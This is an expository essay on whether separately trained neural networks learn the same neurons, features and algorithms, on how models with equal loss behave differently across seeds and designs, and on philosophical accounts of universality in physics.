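Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same way but compute that arrangement with different neurons and connections. Interpretability researchers want to know how similar these parts are across networks, because that determines whether a finding about one network applies to another. In their field, the universality hypothesis is the claim that the same parts recur across networks.

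In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether separately trained networks learn the same features. They trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, and all four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 percent accuracy. They then matched each neuron in one copy with the neuron in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first layer, 17 percent of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37, 63 and 92 percent in the next three layers and fell to 75 percent in the fifth.

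Some neurons with no one-to-one match in the other copy of the network corresponded to several neurons there. In the first two layers, Li and colleagues could predict a neuron from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other copy, about five on average in the first layer and two or three in the second. They concluded that the copies learn the same small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently. The predictions worked poorly in the deeper layers, where matches were rarest.

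In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the idea part of a research program, proposing that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They had found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four convolutional networks. They called this evidence anecdotal and the claim speculative. If the strongest form of the claim were true, they wrote, researchers could compile a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

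### What it would mean for a part to recur

Individual weights are the parts of a network least likely to recur in another. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Two networks could therefore differ only in the order of their hidden neurons and still have different weights at every position.

A neuron recurs in another network if that network has a neuron that is active on the same inputs. Researchers usually measure this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

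Two networks can share a feature without sharing a neuron, because a feature can be any direction in a network's activation space. Suppose x and y are uncorrelated features with equal variance. In network A, one neuron computes x and another computes y. In network B, one neuron computes (x + y)/√2 and another computes (x − y)/√2. No neuron in A has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in B, yet B contains both features exactly, since adding its two neurons gives a multiple of x and subtracting the second from the first gives a multiple of y.

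Correlated responses don't prove that two networks share a feature either. Olah and colleagues point out that a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. To show that a feature recurs, a researcher has to establish what it responds to in each network. For a circuit, the researcher also has to find matching features in several layers and show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

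An algorithm is even more abstract, since two networks that sort a list might go through the same steps using different features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sharing an algorithm from merely giving the same outputs, which networks could do by different methods.

### Small networks that learn group operations

Researchers can check the whole computation in small networks trained on simple tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two elements of a finite group. A group is a set of operations, such as rotations or reorderings, in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. One example is addition modulo 113, where the numbers 0 to 112 are arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock, so 50 + 80 gives 17.

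For this task, the network turns the inputs a and b into the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines them into a rotation through the sum of the two angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is the correct answer. At k = 1, though, the numbers next to the correct answer score 99.8 percent as high. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens the gap, because a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores lower at others.

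For other groups, the same algorithm uses matrices instead of angles. The matrices multiply in the same way as the group's elements combine, and each group has a fixed list of basic matrix families that a network can use. (Mathematicians call them irreducible representations, which have nothing to do with representations in the sense of activations.)

Chughtai and colleagues tested two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts for each combination, and found this algorithm every time. The part of the hidden layer that held the combined matrices accounted for only 8 to 17 percent of the layer's variation, but removing it made the networks perform worse, on average, than random guessing.

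The matrix families a network used differed from run to run. Chughtai and colleagues trained one architecture on the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, from 50 random starts. Most often the network used two of the six nontrivial families, typically the same two. Other runs used different families or more of them, and one family never appeared. Across the seven groups, transformers consistently used fewer families than the simpler perceptrons, although they had more weights. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, because the general method recurs but the particular features and circuits do not.

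In modular addition, some of this variation is unavoidable. Because 113 is prime, the 56 possible frequencies all visit the same points on the circle in different orders, and relabeling the numbers turns any frequency into any other. Nothing in the task favors one of them, so the random start and the choice of training examples determine which frequencies a network learns. Similarly, a uniaxial magnet cooled below its critical temperature must end up pointing either up or down. In the task with five objects, no relabeling of the objects turns one matrix family into another, and networks do learn some families more often than others.

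Networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. Zhong and colleagues (2023), cited by Gurnee and colleagues, found more than one algorithm for modular addition. The single family of algorithms that Chughtai and colleagues found may therefore depend on the architectures and training settings they used.

### Neurons in GPT-2

Language models are too large for anyone to check the whole computation, so early tests compared individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2, trained on the same data from different random starts, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four values. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation after replacing the other copies' neurons with random mixtures of those neurons. They counted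 a neuron as universal if its score exceeded its baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

About 1.3 percent of neurons passed in both the medium-sized GPT-2 (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.2 percent in the small GPT-2. A different random start is about the smallest change one can make to a network, so these figures are a rough upper bound on the share for networks that differ in size, data or architecture.

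The neurons that recur tend to have clear roles. Many respond to one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have a dedicated neuron. Others respond to a comma in the previous position, to medical text, or to a token's position in the passage. Some act on the output, for example by making every year between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token. Universal neurons are active less often than other neurons and have larger weights.

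*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five copies of the model through training and found that more than 80 percent of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Although these neurons are few, removing them raised the loss significantly, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the model's predictions.

### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

To compare directions instead of neurons, researchers first have to find the directions. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation pattern as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers treat each direction in the dictionary as a candidate feature.

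Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a 130-million-weight version of the state-space model Mamba, both trained on the same text dataset. For each feature in the transformer, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature that correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. As controls, they also measured how well features match when the architecture is the same and when the entire network is the same.

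| Features compared between | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | architecture, random start, autoencoder | 0.74 |
| Two copies of Pythia | random start, autoencoder | 0.76 |
| One copy of Pythia, analyzed twice | autoencoder | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues compared features in Pythia, a transformer, with features in Mamba and found a similarity of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Of the 0.26 shortfall, 0.19 appears even when both autoencoders analyze the same network. Retraining the transformer from another random start adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only 0.02. When they compared neurons instead of features, they found almost no similarity between the two architectures.

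The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each transformer feature had twice as many candidate matches, which tends to raise the best correlation. The average also depends on how many simple features the autoencoders find. Features that respond to a single token often matched almost perfectly, while most complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. A complex feature can have the same theme in both networks but respond most strongly to different examples, so a middling score does not always mean the feature is missing from one of them.

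### Variation from the autoencoder

The variation in the last row of the table cannot come from the network, because there is only one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this variation directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization.

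An autoencoder has two weight vectors for each feature, one to detect it and one to write it into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7. This is a fairly demanding test, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

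On Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per autoencoder, 42 percent of the features were shared between autoencoders. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, only 30 percent were shared. Training more autoencoders revealed more of the missing features, but slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unshared features had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise.

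These results look worse than the 0.81 in the table partly because the autoencoders differ. Wang and colleagues used an older type that penalizes large activations. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that type, but most of their results come from TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active for each input. The measures also differ, and two features can be active on nearly the same tokens even if their weight vectors point in somewhat different directions.

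Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the others. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other autoencoders, and 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. Deleting some of the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns, such as a fragment of a word.

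The unstable features differed individually between autoencoders, but together they covered nearly the same subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but represented it with different directions in different runs, so a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues had described the same combination of shared subspaces and different directions in 2015, but they were comparing separate networks, whereas the unstable features came from autoencoders trained on the same network.

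Other experiments show that better tools or more data can remove some of the variation:

- Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching features rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million. The quality of the reconstruction was already close to the reference at the small sizes, so it gives no warning that the features are unreliable.
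- Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested autoencoders on artificial data with a known dictionary. With 3,072 directions to find, a TopK autoencoder recovered them with an average cosine of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the average fell to 0.18. Their own method, which works out the best combination of directions for each input separately, recovered the dictionary almost perfectly in all 16 settings they tried. On real vision and language models, its dictionaries were 17.6 percent more consistent between runs than the average of six kinds of autoencoder.

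More training does not remove all of the instability. In the experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The older, penalty-based autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. An autoencoder can therefore be consistent partly because it leaves out the parts of the activations that are hard to describe.

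A low match between two networks doesn't show that they differ unless the researcher also reports how well one network matches itself. A high match needs a control too, because a tool might find the same directions in any network that processes the same text. To check this, Gerasimov and colleagues analyzed a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, and most of the stable features disappeared. But automatically generated explanations of the untrained network's features could still score well, so a convincing description of a feature is not evidence that the network learned it.

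*PhysSAE* (2026) analyzed networks that solve physical equations. Matched features from autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35. Yet the paper's measure of causal localization was stable across separately trained networks, which suggests that localization is a property of the networks rather than of any one autoencoder's dictionary of features.

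### Shared weight subspaces

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that networks are similar even in their weights, when compared by combinations of weights rather than individual ones. It analyzes about 500 vision transformers, 50 Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights each, and 177 versions of GPT-2. In each collection, a few patterns account for most of the variation among the weights, and one shared set of patterns can represent all 500 vision transformers.

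The shared subspace in the 50 Llama models is evidence of recurrence only if the models were trained independently. It would be surprising in networks with separate random starts, because their hidden neurons end up in unrelated orders, but much less so in models fine-tuned from one released network, because each inherits most of its weights from the original. The same work also reports shared subspaces in convolutional networks trained from scratch, which is a better test, but those networks are much smaller than language models.

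### The level at which recurrence is strongest

Researchers have closely compared one circuit, which performs induction, in a transformer and in Mamba. Induction is the behavior in which a passage contains the token A followed by B, A appears again later, and the model predicts B, as language models often do. In a transformer, one attention head records at each position which token came before. When A appears again, a second head attends to the earlier position that followed an A, which contains B, and raises B's probability.

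Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues traced the behavior by path patching: they replaced the signals along one path inside the network with signals from an altered passage and measured how much the prediction of B weakened. The important step happened in layer 17 of 24, where a component that blends neighboring tokens combined A and B and stored them in the model's running summary. When A appeared again, the model retrieved B from that summary. Mamba stores the pair one position later than a transformer would, for reasons Wang and colleagues could not explain. Mamba and transformers both store B under the label A and look it up later, but with different components.

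The results on the induction circuit and group operations suggest that the general algorithm recurs most strongly across networks. Frequently used features come next. More than 30 percent of the features in Pythia, a transformer, had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Only a few percent of neurons recur, and there is no reason to expect individual weights to recur.

Part of this order follows from the definitions. Two networks with the same circuit share an algorithm, but networks with the same algorithm can have different circuits, so an algorithm can't recur less often than the circuits that carry it out. A loose enough description of an algorithm would fit almost any network that solves the task. The group operations are the most convincing case because Chughtai and colleagues specified the algorithm in equations and tested it by removing parts of the network.

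For networks to form a universality class, the differences between them would also have to shrink with scale, and there is little evidence on whether they do. The medium GPT-2 has a smaller share of recurring neurons than the small one, but Pythia-160M, which is close in size to the small GPT-2, has the same share as the medium one. The medium GPT-2, with about 350 million weights, is also the largest language model in these comparisons of neurons and features across separately trained networks. For Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders on a single network, so they didn't test whether a second Llama, trained from another random start, would learn the same features.

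## How networks with the same loss can behave differently

Separately trained networks share only some of their neurons and features. This would hardly matter to users if the networks all behaved alike, but networks with the same loss can still behave differently, because the loss is an average over a large sample of text. One network can do worse than another on one kind of input and make up for it on a different kind, and inputs missing from the sample do not affect the loss.

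### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only this difference. Infections grow by about 10 percent a day with β = 0.3 per day and D = 5 days, and also with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But at the peak of the epidemic, 6 percent of the population is infected in the first case and 30 percent in the second. A program that fits the early data could return either pair, depending on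 where its search starts.

Misleading training data cause a different kind of failure. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they consider cancerous, a network trained on the photographs will do best by relying on the ink, and every copy should have the same defect, whereas the defects differ between copies when the problem is underspecified. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of failure by training many copies and testing them on unusual inputs.

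In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small added classifier and in the order of the training examples. On the standard test, their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the examples.

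A harder test included pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent across copies. Some copies had learned to use syntax, while others treated a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the two groups lie in separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

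D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 from different random seeds and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pretrained starting point. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in parentheses.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
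| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |

A copy's accuracy on the standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied.

They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings of all 100 models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. But the models differed in how strongly they associated occupations with gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

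Some of the variation between copies can come from using a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the paper estimated that this would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test examples. The larger model's would fall only from 2.24 to 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between the copies. The 66-point range on swapped sentences is far too wide for a small test set to explain.

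### Repeated training of one language model

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended this kind of experiment to pretraining. They assembled ten copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The copies were trained on the same text with the same settings, but had different initial weights and data orders. At each size, the copies had similar benchmark accuracy, with two outliers among the 50 runs. Both outliers had sudden loss spikes during training, so monitoring the loss would have given some warning of trouble.

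The copies agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test, if the models use all four choices equally often, two copies with this κ give different answers to about 37 percent of the questions. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, because the models are small.

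Larger models also vary in specific abilities. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports on eight copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Their benchmark scores varied greatly, even when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed. Their perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable.

In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three copies of a model with 3 billion weights had average benchmark scores between 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points.

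Fine-tuning can produce a much larger spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, differing only in the seed. All three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of responses that never gave the answer in the required form ranged from 3 to 41 percent. Three runs are too few to estimate how common such failures are, but they show that one trained behavior can be reliable while another depends on the seed.

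### Skills that appear in only some runs

In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. They used 200 random seeds for each network size, enough to see the distribution of outcomes. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that solved most of the longer problems and one that solved few.

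This split can make a skill seem to appear suddenly as networks grow. Suppose successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score zero. If a larger network raises the share of successful runs from 40 to 60 percent, the average score rises from 36 to 54 percent, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90. A researcher who trains one network at each size might see a sudden or gradual improvement, depending on the seeds.

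Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 billion weights. They randomized its last attention layer and output layer, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The copies split into two groups by their scores on MMLU questions. One group scored close to zero because its models did not answer in the required format, while the other scored 25 percent, the level of random guessing, or higher. The distribution of training losses across all 80 copies did not show this split and had a single smooth peak. The models' losses on the MMLU questions did show it, so the split was not just an effect of marking answers right or wrong.

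Larger networks vary less in some cases and more in others. All the Qwen copies with 1.5 billion weights scored around chance or above. But when Zhao and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, the larger networks varied more. Networks with three layers clustered around 70 percent accuracy on a test of grammar. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 percent and some scored zero, because the training sentences fit two rules and each run consistently applied one of them.

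The Qwen experiment is a substitute for hundreds of full pretraining runs of a large language model, which would be too expensive. It shows that randomness in the upper layers can determine whether a copy relearns a format, but it does not measure how often full pretraining leaves a large model without some skill.

### Equal losses from different designs

Changing the optimizer or architecture can also alter behavior in ways that don't show up in the loss. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) finds that different optimizers produce different patterns of weights and activations. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same family and size, trained on the same number of tokens per weight, that differ only in weight decay. Some had similar pretraining losses but different accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The weight decay that gave the lowest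 pretraining loss did not always give the best fine-tuned model.

Lower loss does not necessarily lead to higher benchmark scores. In *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026), two versions of a 130-million-weight Mamba model, one trained with Muon and the other with AdamW, differed in loss by 0.017 but had nearly the same average accuracy on seven tasks (41.7 and 42.0 percent). Each did better on some of the tasks. Models this small often score close to chance, so the tasks may have been too hard to show a difference. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes a clearer mismatch in deep language models, where an architecture with a slightly higher training loss did better on benchmarks.

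In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested which abilities improve as the training loss falls. They trained a grid of 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the width, the number of experts in each layer (8 to 256), and the number of experts that process each token (2 to 16). Adding experts while keeping the rest fixed lowered the training loss. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first but could fall when the number of experts grew too large.

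Nakamura and colleagues found that among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token did better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning and extra computation when answering did not remove the difference. The researchers also produced similar gaps by changing the learning rate or the initial weights, so the number of experts is not the only possible cause.

### When loss predicts benchmark scores

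Other experiments have found a much closer relationship between loss and ability. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found that the training data determined how a model's loss on one data set related to its loss on other data sets and tasks. Model size, training settings and even a change from Llama to Mamba generally had little effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this the perplexity–capability correspondence, meaning that models with the same training data and the same perplexity have the same capabilities. They assume it when they use small models to choose between designs. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of different sizes, trained with several ways of stretching limited data, fall on one curve of average benchmark accuracy against loss.

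Researchers can forecast a benchmark score before training the model. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen and colleagues used small models to predict their 7.4-billion-weight network's score on CORE, which averages results from many tasks. They predicted 0.384 and measured 0.387, even though the run was well outside the range of the fit. Their forecast of the network's loss on the correct answers was off by at most 0.002. This is good evidence that average ability can scale smoothly, but it comes from one run and does not test whether each task's score was predictable.

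Scores on individual tasks are often less regular. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted average performance from loss but left individual tasks to future work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the earlier paper's tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the 46 (39 percent). On others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

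Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. On CommonsenseQA, the trend was irregular in one study and smooth in another, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study missed the trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Better experiments might raise the share of predictable tasks above 39 percent. But Nakamura and colleagues used the same training data for all their models and still found that mathematical ability did not follow the loss, so the correspondence between loss and ability has real exceptions.

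One reason for such mismatches is that a multiple-choice score depends on which answer the model ranks first, as *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) explains. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong answer 0.01. If these change to 0.03 and 0.04, the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.41, but the model now chooses the wrong answer. If they change to 0.01 and 0.002 instead, the loss rises by 0.69, but the model still answers correctly, and the ratio between the two probabilities grows from 2 to 5. Averaging over many questions and tasks can cancel some of these changes, which helps explain why average scores are easier to predict.

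### Averages and rare inputs

These experiments suggest that networks can have nearly the same average results over many ordinary inputs but behave very differently on rare or unfamiliar ones. They don't always differ on unfamiliar inputs, though. McCoy's copies of BERT were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the harder test. Networks differ on unfamiliar inputs when the training data leave more than one strategy open.

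Poor performance on rare inputs has little effect on a network's average loss. If one network's loss is 5 higher than another's on one token in 100,000, this raises its average loss by only 0.00005. In the pretraining experiments on learning rates described earlier, changing the random seed shifted the loss by at least 0.011, or 220 times as much. Comparing the two networks' average losses would therefore not reveal the problem.

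Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this unevenness directly. At each of the five sizes, they compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia copies. The copies became more alike early in training, when they mostly reproduced the overall frequencies of words. They then became less alike as they learned to use context, although their loss kept falling. Later, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

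By the end of training, the copies agreed well on frequent tokens but were less alike on rare ones than before training began. This decline is less striking given that untrained networks all assign nearly equal probabilities to every token and so start out very similar. Training still did not make the copies' predictions for rare tokens converge, but the largest models had only 410 million weights, and much larger ones might converge on rare tokens too.

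The choice of optimizer can also matter for rare inputs. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon learns rare classes of data more effectively than Adam, the optimizer that AdamW is based on.

Universality has the same limitation in the central limit theorem. The total of a hundred coin tosses is at least two standard deviations above its mean about 2.8 percent of the time, and so is the total of a hundred random waiting times. But the total of the waiting times is at least five standard deviations above its mean about six times in a million, roughly 20 times as often as the total of the coin tosses. The bell curve describes typical totals well whatever is being added, but estimating the chance of such an extreme total requires knowing whether it comes from coins or waiting times.

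## How universality is explained and whether the explanation can omit microscopic detail

A magnet shares its critical exponent with many other substances but has its own critical temperature. Physicists can calculate the exponent without most of the material's details, and philosophers of physics have disagreed for more than twenty years about why that calculation counts as an explanation. Their disagreement bears on how much someone must know about a system's parts before leaving them out of an explanation.

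### Universality as stability

Batterman uses rainbows to introduce the problem. Raindrops vary in size and shape from one shower to the next, but rainbows always have the same pattern of spacing and brightness. A physicist could explain one rainbow by tracing light through the drops of that shower. Batterman argues that even a collection of such explanations for every rainbow would not explain why rainbows resemble one another, because each would describe a different set of drops without showing why the differences don't matter. In 2002 Batterman had drawn the same distinction between explaining why one strut buckled and explaining why struts in general buckle at some critical load.

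For magnets, Batterman makes this precise with an example from Kadanoff. In the simplest Ising model, each spin interacts only with its nearest neighbors. Now add an interaction between next-nearest neighbors, and let λ be its strength relative to the first. Raising λ from 0 to 1 gives a series of different magnets, each with its own critical temperature. According to Kadanoff's hypothesis, their magnetizations near those temperatures all follow

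M = a m₀(bH, ct)

Here m₀ is the function for λ = 0, H is the external field, and t is the relative distance from that magnet's critical temperature. The numbers a, b and c depend on λ. Changing the interaction therefore only stretches the function's axes, which doesn't change the exponent of a power law. Batterman defines a universality class as a set of systems that such changes can turn into one another without affecting this behavior.

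On this definition, universality is a kind of stability. An explanation must show why the behavior survives changes in the material's details and why the classes depend on dimension and symmetry. The renormalization group does both by showing which changes fade on the way to the fixed point and which do not. Batterman quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve the quantum mechanics of a whole material. Even if it produced the right exponent, Fisher wrote, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case". Running the computer on a thousand materials would establish that they agree without explaining why they do.

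### Models that get the details wrong

Physicists often study a material through a model that misdescribes nearly everything about it. In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) ask how such a model can explain anything. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a simulated fluid whose particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid. Each particle can move in only six directions, whereas a real molecule can move in any direction. When particles collide with zero total momentum, their directions turn by 60 degrees. When the motion of thousands of particles is averaged, it closely resembles the flow of a real fluid. In a simulated pipe, for example, the momentum is greatest in the middle and falls toward the walls along a parabola, as it does when a real liquid flows smoothly.

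The usual answer is that a model explains a real system because it has the relevant features in common with it. The automaton and real fluids share three: particles influence only their neighbors, collisions conserve the number of particles and their momentum, and the large-scale flow has no preferred direction. Batterman and Rice accept this list but argue that it leaves three questions open:

1. Why does the phenomenon require these features?
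2. Why do the remaining differences not matter?
3. Why do such different systems have these features in common?

Their answer is that coarse-graining removes the details in which the systems differ and leaves the features they share. The model can explain the systems' behavior because someone has shown that its inaccuracies are irrelevant to that behavior. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* generalizes this into a rule that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality class. The justification for using a model is therefore only as strong as the evidence that it and the real system share a class.

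A second example comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who explained why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If males are rarer, a son has better mating prospects than a daughter, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren. That tendency spreads until the numbers are equal. The explanation applies to species with very different mating habits, as long as sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. If a son took twice the resources, the model would predict two daughters for every son. It is plausible that mating habits are irrelevant here, but no renormalization calculation shows this. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, points out that Batterman and Rice don't say which mathematical method would replace renormalization.

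### Whether shared features are enough

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, raises three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, if the automaton explains a real fluid because both belong to one universality class, then the fluid should also explain the automaton, but scientists don't explain a simple model by the behavior of a messy real system. Second, Lange argues that flowing to the same fixed point is itself a common feature, so Batterman and Rice end up with the kind of account they reject. Third, an explanation doesn't have to explain its own premises. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

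McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern that many fluids and the automaton all follow. Neither the automaton nor the fluid explains the other. The renormalization argument explains why they behave alike, and without it the resemblance might be a mathematical coincidence. McKenna grants that flowing to the same fixed point may count as a common feature, but says that citing it explains little without the account of how coarse-graining removes the other details.

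This answers the objection about direction, but it means the minimal model no longer explains the behavior of any particular fluid by itself. The explanation now comes entirely from the argument that the model and the fluid belong to the same class.

Povich disputes that argument. He says renormalization shows that certain details are irrelevant, but not why. For example, the human cerebellum seems to play no part in consciousness, although it has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, and someone can know this without knowing the reason. Povich also compares universality to rolling. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Their color makes no difference, and we can explain why they roll without a theory of color or a reason why apples and bowling balls are both round. If every shared feature had to be explained, the explanations would never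 end.

Povich is right about the third of Batterman and Rice's questions. Water has no preferred direction, while many liquid crystals do because their molecules are shaped like rods. Chemistry, rather than coarse-graining, explains why one substance has rod-shaped molecules and another doesn't.

On the second question, the comparison with the cerebellum is less convincing. Renormalization also gives how quickly the effect of each irrelevant detail shrinks, so a physicist can estimate how large a sample must be, and how close to its critical temperature, before the detail stops mattering. Knowing only that the cerebellum is irrelevant to consciousness gives no comparable information. Povich concedes in a footnote that the distinction between showing that a detail is irrelevant and showing why it is irrelevant looks blurry for the lattice gas.

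The rolling example also depends on mechanics, a theory everyone already has, to explain why roundness matters to rolling. Lange and the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger hold similar views, and Batterman replies to both that physicists needed the renormalization group to learn why dimension and symmetry matter to an exponent. The history supports this reply. As Saatsi and Reutlinger (2017) note in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, the older mean-field theory already predicted universality, but too much of it, with the same exponents in every dimension. The puzzle was why the agreement had limits. In 1960 a physicist could have pointed out that xenon and a uniaxial magnet are both three-dimensional, but the best available theory implied that dimension made no difference to the exponents.

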